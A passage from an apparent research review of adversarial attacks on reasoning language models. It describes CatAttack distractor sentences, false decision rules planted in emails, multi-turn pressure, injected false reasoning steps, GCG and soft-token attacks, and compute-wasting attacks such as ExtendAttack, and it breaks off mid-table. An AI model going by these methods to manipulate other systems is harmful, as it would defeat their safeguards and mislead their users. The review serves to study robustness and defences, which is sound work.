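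Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong. They leave for future work the problem of ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system, since a developer could try to pass an audit without meeting its purpose. They also accept that black-box tests can't reveal what developers intended and that some audits need more information, such as output probabilities. Their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is therefore smaller than the two papers' titles suggest.

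Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a system meets a requirement. One of their examples is a limit on the worst case:

$$\max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) \le \eta$$

Here $\ell$ measures how bad the system's output is for input $x$, $S$ is the set of inputs that the requirement covers, and $\eta$ is the worst result allowed. If auditors presume that the system complies, it passes unless they find a bad output. They can instead presume that it fails until the developer shows otherwise, which gives the developer a reason to hand over more evidence. But when $S$ contains every possible five-token prefix, no realistic number of queries could prove that the system complies.

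Average accuracy is much easier to bound than accuracy under attack. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 questions at random from real traffic and the system answers them all correctly. If the true error rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. This gives a lower bound on average accuracy, but the bound holds only while the traffic stays the same, and an attacker can change the traffic.

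### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Black-box attackers can lower the accuracy of reasoning models without optimised gibberish. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would cause errors when added to any maths problem. Their method, CatAttack, runs the search on DeepSeek V3 because reasoning models are slower and more expensive to query. GPT-4o rewrote each problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve it, and a third model checked the answer. GPT-4o then revised its rewrite, for up to 20 rounds per problem.

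DeepSeek V3 correctly solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems, and the search made it fail on 574 of those, or 35%. Rajeev and colleagues then gave the 574 altered problems to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, which answered 114 of them wrongly. When they read the altered problems, they found that only about 60% kept their original meaning, and that R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures out of 114. Natural-sounding attacks can need more checking than gibberish because fluent text is more likely to change the question.

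From the successful attacks, Rajeev and colleagues picked three endings that don't depend on the problem. They are advice to save at least 20% of your earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. In one example, a model had to find the probability of at least ten heads in twelve coin flips, given that the first two were heads. It gave the correct answer, 7/128, without the remark about cats, but gave the wrong answer, 7/32, with it.

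They tested the three endings on 225 new problems. Their headline result is that R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose about 2.8 times, to 8.0%. This comparison exaggerates the effect because the higher figures count a problem as a failure if any of the three endings led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the chance of an error in a single attempt, and errors are independent, R1 would fail at least once in three attempts on 4.4% of problems with nothing added. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model. The true figures for chance alone would be lower, since errors tend to recur on the same hard problems.

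The results for single endings avoid this problem and show smaller effects. R1's error rate rose by a factor of 1.7 with the savings advice and 2.0 with the suggested answer, and did not change with the remark about cats. On the smaller model, the error rate rose by a factor of 1.94 with the advice and 1.24 with each of the other two endings. Neither model's results support the claim in the paper's abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of an error.

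The endings also made some replies longer. R1's reply more than doubled in length in 16.2% of cases, compared with 9.9% for OpenAI's o1, 6.0% for o3-mini and 32.5% for the smaller model. But reply length varies by chance, and Rajeev and colleagues' table of slowdowns doesn't include repeated runs of the unaltered problems, which would show how much of the increase the endings caused.

Once someone has found such a sentence, they could post it online, and anyone could use it without access to the target. But a developer can also collect the published sentences and train a model to ignore them. Gilmer and colleagues note more generally that an attack which doesn't depend on the defender's model gives the defender a fixed target. A model that passes a test with known sentences may have learned to ignore only those sentences.

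### False rules for making a decision

*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) studied a more damaging attack that also needs no queries to its target. An application asks a model to classify text, such as an email, and the attacker controls only that text. The attacker adds a false decision rule to it, for example that only emails with active links now count as spam. A spam email with no links then seems to pass. The model still does its task, but uses the wrong criteria.

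The attacker has a second model list reasons why texts belong in each category, then picks reasons that don't apply to the target text, presents them as required conditions and adds a short argument that the text doesn't meet them. Against Qwen3-4B, this reversed 92.7% of previously correct decisions about spam, 89.9% about toxic comments and 78.2% about negative reviews. Against the larger Gemma-3-27B, it reversed at least 93% in all three tasks.

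Much of the attack's success depends on the false argument. Without it, the figures for Qwen3-4B fell to 59.2%, 61.6% and 35.3%. The attacker needs little knowledge of the application's data. When Liu and colleagues took their reasons from 1,000 invented emails instead of the real collection, they still reversed 97.9% of Gemma's decisions about spam. The attack succeeded less often against two defences that train models to ignore instructions hidden in data. Its success rate fell to between 55% and 59% on spam, and to 15.2% on toxic comments against the stronger defence.

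Liu and colleagues also found that attacks tended to succeed more often on combinations of model and task with higher accuracy without an attack (correlation 0.616, $p = 0.014$). They suggest that models do well on easy tasks by relying on shortcuts, which an attacker can replace with false ones.

This correlation doesn't show that more capable models are less robust. It comes from only 15 combinations of five models and three tasks, and results that share a model or a task are not independent. Spam detection may be easier than the other tasks and also more open to false rules, which could produce a correlation even if better models were no easier to fool. The squared correlation is 0.38, so most of the variation has some other source.

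All five target models have public weights, so Liu and colleagues could have compared their attack with a gradient search on the same questions. The tasks are also short classifications, whereas a maths problem takes several steps that depend on one another. Adding a false rule is a less neutral change than adding a fact about the length of a week, because the model has to work out which source to trust. The correct label stays the same, since the rule comes from the email and not from the application.

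### Repeated pressure from a user

A user can also make a model abandon a correct answer by challenging it. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models released in 2025 on 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight follow-up messages in random order. Some asked whether it was sure. Others insulted it, claimed expertise, said most people disagreed or suggested a particular wrong answer.

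Li, Krishnan and Padman report accuracy averaged over eight follow-up messages, and separately count the questions on which a model never changed its answer. For questions the model first got right, this count gives worst-case accuracy over the eight messages.

| Model | Correct at first, out of 700 | Average accuracy under pressure | Correct after every follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 98.5% | 591 (95%) |
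| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 98.9% | 545 (94%) |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 97.7% | 558 (93%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 96.3% | 500 (87%) |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 97.1% | 555 (86%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 96.5% | 537 (84%) |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 95.0% | 501 (80%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 89.9% | 383 (60%) |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 86.3% | 317 (48%) |

Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy but kept fewer than half of its correct answers through every round. Its average is much higher because it usually recovered after changing a correct answer. Eight of the nine models did slightly to moderately better than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, on a score that gives more weight to early rounds.

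Models also had different weaknesses. Claude 4.5 was especially likely to give way when told most people disagreed. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective message against every model, while claiming to be an expert worked least well overall.

Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because the models ran with their default random sampling. None of the eight messages was a neutral request to repeat the answer, which would have helped measure this effect. If a model gave the correct answer in 98% of its replies, it would stay correct through all eight messages on about 85% of questions. Chance could therefore explain much of the loss in models that scored near 85%, but not the results of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 4.5.

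These messages are more realistic than gibberish because people who are merely mistaken also send them. The test is still mild, because the researchers fixed the messages in advance, and they note that an attacker who adapted to the replies might find other weaknesses. Giving way to pressure on multiple-choice questions may also differ from making an error partway through a long calculation.

### A false step inside the reasoning

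Researchers sometimes call an attack "black-box" even when it needs more than ordinary access. Promptfoo's *Adversarial Context Reasoning Brittleness*, an entry in a catalogue of language model weaknesses, describes an attack that puts a false step into a model's reasoning. The entry lists the attacker's access as black-box. Its source is *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, in which Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's correct chain of thought, replaced the next part with a plausible mistake written by GPT-5, and made the model continue from there.

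Users of a hosted model can't normally edit its chain of thought, so the experiment gives the attacker more access than a real one would normally have. The attack is realistic when the reasoning comes from outside the model, for example when a user pastes in a partial solution or one AI system continues the work of another.

Four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave the right final answer on only 12.4% to 14.7% of GSM8K problems, although they had solved each of these problems four times out of four without the mistake. The catalogue entry's claim that stronger models are more vulnerable comes from an earlier paper that Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues cite. Their own results don't show this. The largest of the four models scored highest, by a small margin.

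They also tested small edits to the wording, grammar and meaning of questions, which any user could make. Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 22.1% of the edited questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, even though it had reliably answered the originals. That is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Such a large drop from mild edits suggests that some edits may have changed the correct answer.

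Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues then trained the models on false steps that the models had generated themselves. After this training, the models recovered from GPT-5's mistakes on 95.6% to 98.7% of problems. But GPT-5 had not adapted its mistakes to the newly trained models, and an attacker who tailored mistakes to them might still find some that work.

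## What access to internals adds against models that reason in words

How much access to a model's weights helps an attacker depends on whether the attacker can get a useful gradient, which is hard when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Why the gradient gets lost in a long chain

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer 13 to the library question. If the model answers at once, a single backward pass shows how each prefix token affects the probability of 13. An explicit reasoning model first writes a chain $r$, which may be more than 1,000 tokens long. The probability of an answer $y$ then depends on which chain the model happens to write:

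$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{5000}$ chains of 1,000 tokens. The attacker can't add them all up and has to let the model write a sample of chains instead. The gradient is an average over such chains:

$$\nabla p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\, \nabla p(y \mid x, r) + p(y \mid x, r)\, \nabla \log p(r \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here $\nabla p(y \mid x, r)$ is the direct effect of the prefix on the answer when the chain stays the same, and the attacker can compute it exactly for any one chain. The rest of the formula is the indirect effect, which the prefix has by changing the chain. Chains that don't lead to 13 contribute almost nothing to the indirect effect, so if only one chain in 10,000 does, the attacker needs tens of thousands of samples for a usable estimate. But the indirect effect is probably more important in arithmetic,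 where a wrong answer usually follows from a wrong step.

Written reasoning also makes every trial take more compute. With 1,200 GCG candidates and reasoning chains of 1,000 tokens each, the model writes 1.2 million tokens for each question.

### Aiming at the first words of the reasoning

Attackers can avoid the problem by targeting the start of the model's reasoning, which is only a few tokens from the prompt, instead of the answer. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* when they tested TARS, a method that trains models to reason about whether a request is harmful. They used GCG to try to make the model start a harmful reply where its reasoning should begin. They considered targeting the answer itself infeasible because of the computation required and the size of the search.

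The attack mostly disrupted the format of the reasoning. Only 68.7% of the TARS model's replies still contained the marker that ends the reasoning. Of those, 92.8% were safe, compared with 83.8% of the rest, so about 90% of all replies were safe. In some replies, the model wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, then ended the reasoning and gave a safe answer.

Kim and colleagues also used PAIR, a black-box attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. About 94% of the TARS model's replies under PAIR were safe, so GCG was slightly more effective against it. PAIR was more effective against a model that had learned to reason by imitating written examples. Among that model's replies with intact reasoning, 27% were harmful under PAIR and 17% under GCG. GCG's access to the gradient therefore gave the attacker a small advantage at best.

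This result is weak evidence about the strongest possible white-box attack. Kim and colleagues accept that more computation or a better target string would make GCG stronger, though they expect a stronger GCG would also work better against the models they compared with TARS. For the target string, they suggest the opening of a chain of thought that leads to a harmful answer.

A maths test could use the same idea, with a wrong first step such as "0.50 × 8 = 5" as the target. This target is short enough for a gradient search to handle, and Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues found that models often fail to recover from such mistakes. However, their attacker could edit the chain directly, whereas a prefix would have to make the model write the false step itself.

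### Aiming at a recorded chain

The other way round the problem is to hold the chain fixed. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let a model reason about a set of training problems and recorded what it wrote. They then looked for soft tokens $s$ that make the model likely to write the recorded chain $r$ followed by a wrong answer $\tilde{y}$:

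$$\max_s \; \big[\log p(r \mid x, s) + \log p(\tilde{y} \mid x, s, r)\big]$$

Because $r$ is now ordinary text that the attacker feeds into the model, one pass gives an exact gradient. The attacker trains the soft tokens to change the answer but not the reasoning, so the attack relies entirely on the input's direct effect on the answer.

The GCG attack of Chen and colleagues is harder to classify because the score it maximizes has no term for a chain of thought. For a model that reasons in words, the gradient therefore depends on which chain the tester uses to compute it. A poorly chosen chain would weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is.

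With five-token prefixes, the attack still lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 40.7% to 25.3% on GSM8K and from 58.0% to 37.0% on SVAMP, another set of school arithmetic problems. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 80.0% to 65.0% on SVAMP, but only from 98.0% to 95.0% on the easier MultiArith. Across all three datasets, the two models kept between 62% and 97% of their original accuracy. The DeepSeek model, trained specifically for reasoning, kept more of its accuracy on every dataset. Its reasoning may have protected it, or may have made effective prefixes harder to find.

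### More thinking time for o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, resist attacks better when they reason for longer. They changed only the amount of reasoning and did not train the models against the attacks. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run the white-box part of the study, because the weights are private.

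Each prompt contained a marked section, an instruction to ignore everything in that section, and a maths problem. The attacker controlled only the marked section. The problems were additions and multiplications of two-digit numbers (some figure captions give four digits) and questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The attacker had one of three goals:

- make the model answer 42, whatever the problem
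- make it give the right answer plus 1
- make it give the right answer times 7

For the last two goals, the model has to solve the problem and then change the result. Because the prompt specifies which text to ignore, the right answer is unambiguous. The test therefore measures whether a model keeps following an instruction, which is a different skill from ignoring an unmarked irrelevant fact.

| Attack | Access | How the team measured effort | What more thinking time did |
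|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Black-box, fixed text | Length of the text | Success fell towards zero for any given length |
| Model-driven | Black-box, adaptive | Number of attempts, up to 25 | Success fell |
| Soft tokens without a limit | White-box, adaptive | Number of soft tokens and training steps | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but a few more soft tokens brought it close to 100% |
| Soft tokens with a limit on their norm | White-box, adaptive | Number of soft tokens and training steps | Success fell, but enough soft tokens still worked well at the longest thinking times |

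In the many-shot attack, the attacker fills the marked section with solved examples that all end in the kind of answer the attacker wants. The attack succeeded more often with longer texts and less often when the model had more time to think. However, when the goal was to multiply the answer by 7, success first rose with thinking time and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think it rose at first because a model with very little time can't follow the attacker's pattern.

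In the model-driven attack, a smaller reasoning model writes the attack text, reads a description of how the target responded, and tries again. This attacker needs no gradient and can adapt to the target, which Chen and colleagues' fixed list of sentences can't do. Its success also fell as thinking time increased on the maths tasks, but it kept succeeding within a few attempts on harmful requests, where the rules left room for interpretation.

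Soft tokens were the only white-box attack. The team trained them on one set of problems and tested them on new problems of the same type. Without a limit, the soft tokens' norm (the length of the vector) grew to more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary token. In the limited version, the team shrank the soft tokens back to the average norm of ordinary tokens every few steps. The team reported results from this version for multiplication with the goal of adding 1, and warned that the limit makes the search harder, so a better search might find stronger soft tokens.

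An example with a single unlimited soft token shows how the attack works. The model had to find the smallest positive integer $b$ for which $x^2 + bx + 2008$ factors into two brackets with integer coefficients. It listed the factor pairs, found that 8 and 251 give the smallest sum, and wrote that the answer was 259. Its reasoning also included a reminder to ignore the marked text. All of this reasoning was correct, but the model's final answer was 42.

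In the example with a limited soft token, by contrast, the model copied out the strange text several times and read it differently each time, but then multiplied 86 by 72 correctly. Under this kind of attack, the models tended to reason for longer than usual.

Zaremba and colleagues call soft tokens an unrealistic attack and suggest that they may give an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, but their results are not an upper limit on text attacks in general. The best possible soft token is at least as harmful as the best typed token, since every typed token is also a vector. But a search may not find the best soft token, and a many-shot attacker can use thousands of typed tokens, compared with a handful of soft ones.

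Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that gets a model to think less, and added it to a many-shot attack with 64 examples. This often raised the attack's success rate against o1-mini but had less effect on o1-preview. If shortening the reasoning helps an attacker, the reasoning was presumably helping the model resist the attack.

More thinking didn't always help. At all but the lowest setting, the attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of replies with the longest reasoning than on replies of median length. The team thinks the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. It's also possible that the attack confuses the model first, and the confusion makes it think for longer.

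### Results from newer models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated part of this work on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families. They cut the reasoning off at a chosen length, or told the model to continue if it stopped early. As that length increased from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow such instructions. With more time, a model is more likely to notice and apply that rule. They found no clear gain on harmful requests.

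The attack in that test was a fixed set of texts. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports a much smaller effect against a stronger attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write planted instructions. A single attempt against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the figures were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The number of attempts mattered far more than the reasoning effort. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each level, so an attacker retrained against high effort might have closed even this small gap.

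More reasoning can also make a model easier to mislead. In *RedPhys* (2026), a study of models that interpret images of the physical world, planted text misled Qwen3.5-9B in 54.6% of cases with reasoning off and about 66% with it on. Reasoning made almost no difference to three attacks on the images themselves. The most successful one worked in 53.1% of cases without reasoning and 53.4% at the highest setting. The medium and high settings produced replies of similar average length (1,958 and 2,080 tokens), so the study mainly compares reasoning with no reasoning.

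Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using 200 pictures altered to fool other models. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest thinking time. To explain this, McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input, and that this depends on whether it saw something similar in training.

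McDonald and colleagues then tested white-box attacks on three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. These models don't reason at length, so the researchers added computation by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt up to five times. They counted the steps PGD needed to force a wrong answer with perturbations of at most 64 on the scale of 0 to 255.

| Adversarial training | No instruction | Instruction once | Five times |
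|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 steps | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Only the model with heavy adversarial training gained much, and most of its gain came from adding the instruction once. Repeating it four more times added 12.4 steps, but each average comes from only 12 cases and has a standard error of 8 to 10 steps. Even a 63-step PGD attack takes little compute. The table shows that a longer prompt slows an attacker down, but it does not establish that written reasoning protects a model.

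McDonald and colleagues also tested a model that does reason at length, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, on the same 200 altered pictures, which are a black-box attack on this model. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens helped significantly only after they had retrained the part of the model that processes images. If the attack corrupts that processing, the model reasons from wrong information about the picture. With one picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original model mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout, and gave the wrong answer.

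These studies are broadly consistent. More reasoning helps when the model can read the attacker's text and has a rule for handling it, and the benefit shrinks when the attacker adapts or alters an image. None of the studies includes a white-box text search on a large, recent reasoning model, so the soft-token results on o1-preview and o1-mini are the closest thing to evidence about what gradient access adds against such models.

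### Attacks that make the reasoning longer

A long chain of reasoning is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who only wants to waste computing power, because the attacker doesn't need a particular answer at the end. The model can either continue or stop at every point in the text, so every point provides a signal the attacker's search can use.

In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) used GCG to find a ten-token suffix for each question. They first collected long replies from the model as targets. They then searched for a suffix that makes those replies more likely, makes words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", more likely, and makes the markers that end the reasoning and the reply less likely.

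Targets of more than 1,000 tokens were a problem at first, because most words in a long reply are predictable without the prompt and give the search little information. Si and colleagues therefore kept only the 1% of tokens that depended most on the prompt. In their tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised the average reasoning length from 660 to 1,100 tokens, and the full attack raised it to 1,914.

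The same model wrote 574 tokens of reasoning on GSM8K questions without an attack, 496 with ten random tokens added and 668 with the CatAttack sentence about cats. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the figures were 169, 167 and 237, compared with 1,531 under attack. The main claim of a three- to ninefold increase covers only the reasoning. The final answers became shorter, so whole replies grew 2.5-fold for the Llama model and 3.6-fold for the Qwen model. Energy use rose 2.7-fold and 3.2-fold, respectively.

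The attack also made the models more accurate on one of the two datasets. The Llama model's score rose from 70% to 92% and the Qwen model's from 82% to 88%. With 50 questions per dataset, those are gains of 11 and 3 questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the other dataset, ORCA. A tester who measured only retained accuracy would have missed the attack or mistaken it for an improvement.

Si and colleagues compared their gradient-based search with text that nobody had optimised for length. The comparison shows that searching works, but not that the search needs a gradient. A black-box attacker can also search, by counting the tokens in each reply and keeping the changes that make it longer, but the study didn't test this attack.

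The search also takes a lot of compute. It runs for 1,000 steps with 64 candidates each, or up to 64,000 trials per question, on targets that average about 1,250 tokens. The attacker therefore processes some 80 million tokens to make one reply about 1,235 tokens longer, and would have to use the same suffix roughly 65,000 times before the victim had processed as many extra tokens. The attack makes economic sense only if the suffix keeps working on other questions or other people's models.

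*ExtendAttack*, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), needs neither gradients nor a search. The attacker replaces some letters in a question with numerical codes and adds a note on how to read them. The model has to decode the question before it can answer. In the table, HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks and AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students.

| Attack | Access | Model | Test | Tokens per reply | Increase | Accuracy |
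|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive Reasoning Attack | White-box | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 839 → 2,074 | 2.5 times | 70% → 92% |
| Excessive Reasoning Attack | White-box | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 479 → 1,724 | 3.6 times | 82% → 88% |
| ExtendAttack | Black-box | o3 | HumanEval | 769 → 2,153 | 2.8 times | 97.6% → 97.6% |
| ExtendAttack | Black-box | o3-mini | HumanEval | 839 → 2,999 | 3.6 times | 97.0% → 96.3% |
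| ExtendAttack | Black-box | Qwen3-32B | HumanEval | 3,413 → 5,535 | 1.6 times | 97.6% → 97.6% |
| ExtendAttack | Black-box | o3 | AIME 2024 | 8,571 → 11,798 | 1.4 times | 90.8% → 86.7% |

The black-box attack lengthened replies by about as much as the white-box attack, and against stronger models. Relative to normal length, the increase looks largest where the normal reply is short. Against o3, ExtendAttack added 1,384 tokens on HumanEval and 3,227 on AIME 2024, but the ratio on AIME is only half as large. Zhu and colleagues stress that accuracy stays about the same, which is true for the programming tasks, but on AIME it fell by 2 to 6 points in seven of eight comparisons and rose in the eighth. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so some of this may be chance.

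An older black-box attack, OverThinking, inserts an unrelated puzzle into the prompt. It lengthened o3-mini's replies on HumanEval from 839 to 9,200 tokens, while accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. The stronger o3 mostly ignored the puzzle and wrote 951 tokens. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 65.9%.

The two main attacks waste computation in different ways. ExtendAttack gives the model more work, because it must decode the question before it can answer. The white-box attack makes the model keep reasoning even though the question is no harder. A developer could block the encoded text with a filter, but would have to change the model's behavior to fix unnecessary reasoning.

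Soft tokens can take this further. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a search for a vector that keeps a model reasoning indefinitely when an attacker places it before any problem. Training uses ordinary pairs of problems and answers, and encourages the model to keep reasoning at each punctuation mark. The attack is as unrealistic as the soft tokens used on o1.

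### Protection or a harder search

A gradient search may fail against an explicit model because writing out the steps protects the model, leaving fewer harmful prefixes to find. It may also fail because the search misses prefixes that do exist, in which case the model only looks robust, as with gradient masking in image classifiers.

Some of the protection from longer thinking is clearly real. The many-shot attack involves no search and uses the same text however long the model thinks, yet its success fell towards zero as o1-preview and o1-mini thought for longer. A harder search can't explain that drop. The same goes for the fixed instructions that Wu and colleagues planted. But resistance to particular texts, with a rule in the prompt about what to ignore, doesn't show how the model would do against the worst possible text.

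The soft-token results suggest that written reasoning leaves at least one weakness. The model correctly worked out 259 but answered 42. An input that acts directly on the answer can override correct reasoning, however long. It is unknown whether typed text can do this as reliably.

The falling success of soft tokens may also be partly due to the search. Its objective sums the log probabilities of every token in the recorded chain and the wrong answer. When the chain is 2,000 tokens long and the answer is one or two, nearly all the terms in that sum come from the chain. Si and colleagues had a similar problem with long targets and got much better results by ignoring 99% of the tokens. Giving the wrong answer more weight might make soft tokens more effective at long thinking times.

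An experiment could separate the two explanations by trying every prefix in a small set. A tester could take an explicit model with 1.5 billion parameters, turn off its randomness, and allow only one-token prefixes, of which there are about 128,000. Trying them all on 100 questions, with chains of 500 tokens, means generating 6.4 billion tokens, which is feasible for such a small model. The tester would then repeat the test with the same model answering immediately, and count only questions that it gets right both ways without a prefix.

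This would give the true worst-case accuracy $A^*$ with and without reasoning, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound on it. The tester would then run GCG on the same questions to get $A_{\text{attack}}$. If $A^*$ is higher with reasoning, reasoning protects the model. If the gap $A_{\text{attack}} - A^*$ is wider with reasoning, reasoning hinders the search. Both could be true. Running a search without gradients for the same number of trials would show how much the gradient contributes.

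One-token prefixes may behave differently from longer ones, which are too numerous to test exhaustively. To study longer prefixes, the tester could train a model to fail whenever it is given a secret five-token prefix, so that at least one failure is known to exist, and check whether GCG finds a working prefix less often when the model reasons first. This would measure how well GCG works against written reasoning, though a weakness added by training may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

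## How latent reasoning models fare under attack

A latent reasoning model's chain has only a few steps, and none of them requires choosing a discrete token. The model therefore lacks two obstacles that a long written chain presents to an attacker. If those obstacles explain why gradient attacks do only moderate damage to explicit models, the same attacks should do far more damage to latent ones. Chen and colleagues tested eight latent models, and most lost nearly all their accuracy.

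### Eight latent models and their baselines

Five of the models, CODI, SIM-CoT, PCCoT, CoLaR and RoT, solve maths problems in text. SIM-CoT trains its latent tokens to match written steps, PCCoT computes its latent tokens in parallel, CoLaR predicts compressed versions of the written steps, and RoT learns from images of written steps. The other three, LVR, Monet and SkiLa, answer questions about pictures and use latent tokens to represent visual content.

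| Latent model | Input | Base model | Did the study also test the base model as an explicit baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | Text | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes |
| CoLaR | Text | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes |
| SIM-CoT, PCCoT | Text | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | No |
| RoT | Text | Qwen3-VL-2B | No |
| LVR, Monet, SkiLa | Images and text | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes |

For text, the closest comparisons are between CODI and Llama and between CoLaR and DeepSeek, although the latent models have had extra training that their baselines have not.

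The attacks take so much computation that Chen and colleagues used random samples of each benchmark. They took 300 questions from GSM8K and 100 each from SVAMP and MultiArith. For images, they took 150 from MMVP and 100 each from V\*, whose questions are about details in large pictures, and MMStar, a broad set of questions that require looking at the picture. In a sample of 100, one question changes the score by a percentage point, so small differences between models mean little.

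### How the gradient reaches the prefix

GCG needs to know how each token in the prefix affects the model's preference for a wrong answer. For the latent text models, Chen and colleagues computed this in five steps:

1. Convert the prefix and the question into vectors and run the model on them, keeping track of every operation.
2. Feed the last hidden state back in as the next input, and repeat for each latent step. At every step, the model also looks back at the question through its cache, a store of intermediate results for earlier positions.
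3. Start the answer and subtract the right answer's score from the wrong answer's. These scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities.
4. Trace the difference back through the answer, the latent steps and the cache to the vector for each prefix token.
5. Multiply the resulting gradient by the vector for every token in the vocabulary, which ranks the possible replacements.

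If $e$ stands for the prefix vectors and $S$ for the difference between the two scores, the gradient is

$$\frac{dS}{de} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial e} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{de}$$

The first term is the prefix's direct effect on the answer. The sum is its indirect effect through the $N$ latent tokens, including what each latent token passes on to the next. Someone attacking an explicit model has to estimate this indirect effect from a sample of written chains, or ignore it by holding one chain fixed. Against a latent model, one backward pass gives both effects exactly.

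The short chain also keeps the gradient large enough to use. If each step shrank the gradient by 10%, about half of it would remain after six steps, but only about $10^{-46}$ of it after 1,000. The cache also links latent steps directly to the question, which gives the gradient a shorter path back.

Trials also take little compute. Testing 1,200 candidate prefixes takes CODI 7,200 latent steps per question, whereas an explicit model might have to write 1.2 million tokens.

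Chen and colleagues computed the image attack's gradient at the question's final punctuation mark, just before latent reasoning starts, so the gradient doesn't pass through the reasoning steps. PGD therefore changes the answer the model favours before reasoning, and the attack succeeds only if the reasoning fails to correct that preference.

### Accuracy under white-box attack

The next table shows accuracy on the text benchmarks before and after the five-token attack. The attacked figures are averages over three runs.

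| Model | Reasoning | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Explicit | 40.7% → 25.3% | 58% → 37.0% | 61% → 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Explicit | 77.3% → 61.4% | 80% → 65.0% | 98% → 95.0% |
| CODI | Latent | 56.0% → 3.9% | 61% → 2.0% | 98% → 7.0% |
| SIM-CoT | Latent | 42.7% → 0.9% | 36% → 1.7% | 93% → 1.3% |
| PCCoT | Latent | 48.3% → 1.1% | 49% → 0.7% | 95% → 3.7% |
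| CoLaR | Latent | 27.3% → 0.2% | 47% → 0.0% | 88% → 1.0% |
| RoT | Latent | 24.3% → 4.2% | 49% → 11.3% | 58% → 3.7% |

On GSM8K, CODI fell from 168 correct answers to about 12, while Llama fell from 122 to 76. CoLaR fell from 82 to fewer than one on average, while DeepSeek fell from 232 to 184. A three-token prefix was nearly as effective, and no latent model scored above 8% on GSM8K with it. MultiArith problems are easy, and four of the latent models originally solved at least 88% of them, but none solved more than 7% under the five-token attack.

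The attack was also less consistent against the explicit models. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy under attack over the three runs was 5.6 percentage points for Llama, 3.4 for DeepSeek, and below one for every latent model. An attacker who ran the search three times and kept every success would probably lower Llama's accuracy noticeably more than the average run did, but could lower CoLaR's hardly any further. The averages therefore probably make the explicit models look somewhat more robust than they are.

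The results for images are much closer:

| Model | Reasoning | V\* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
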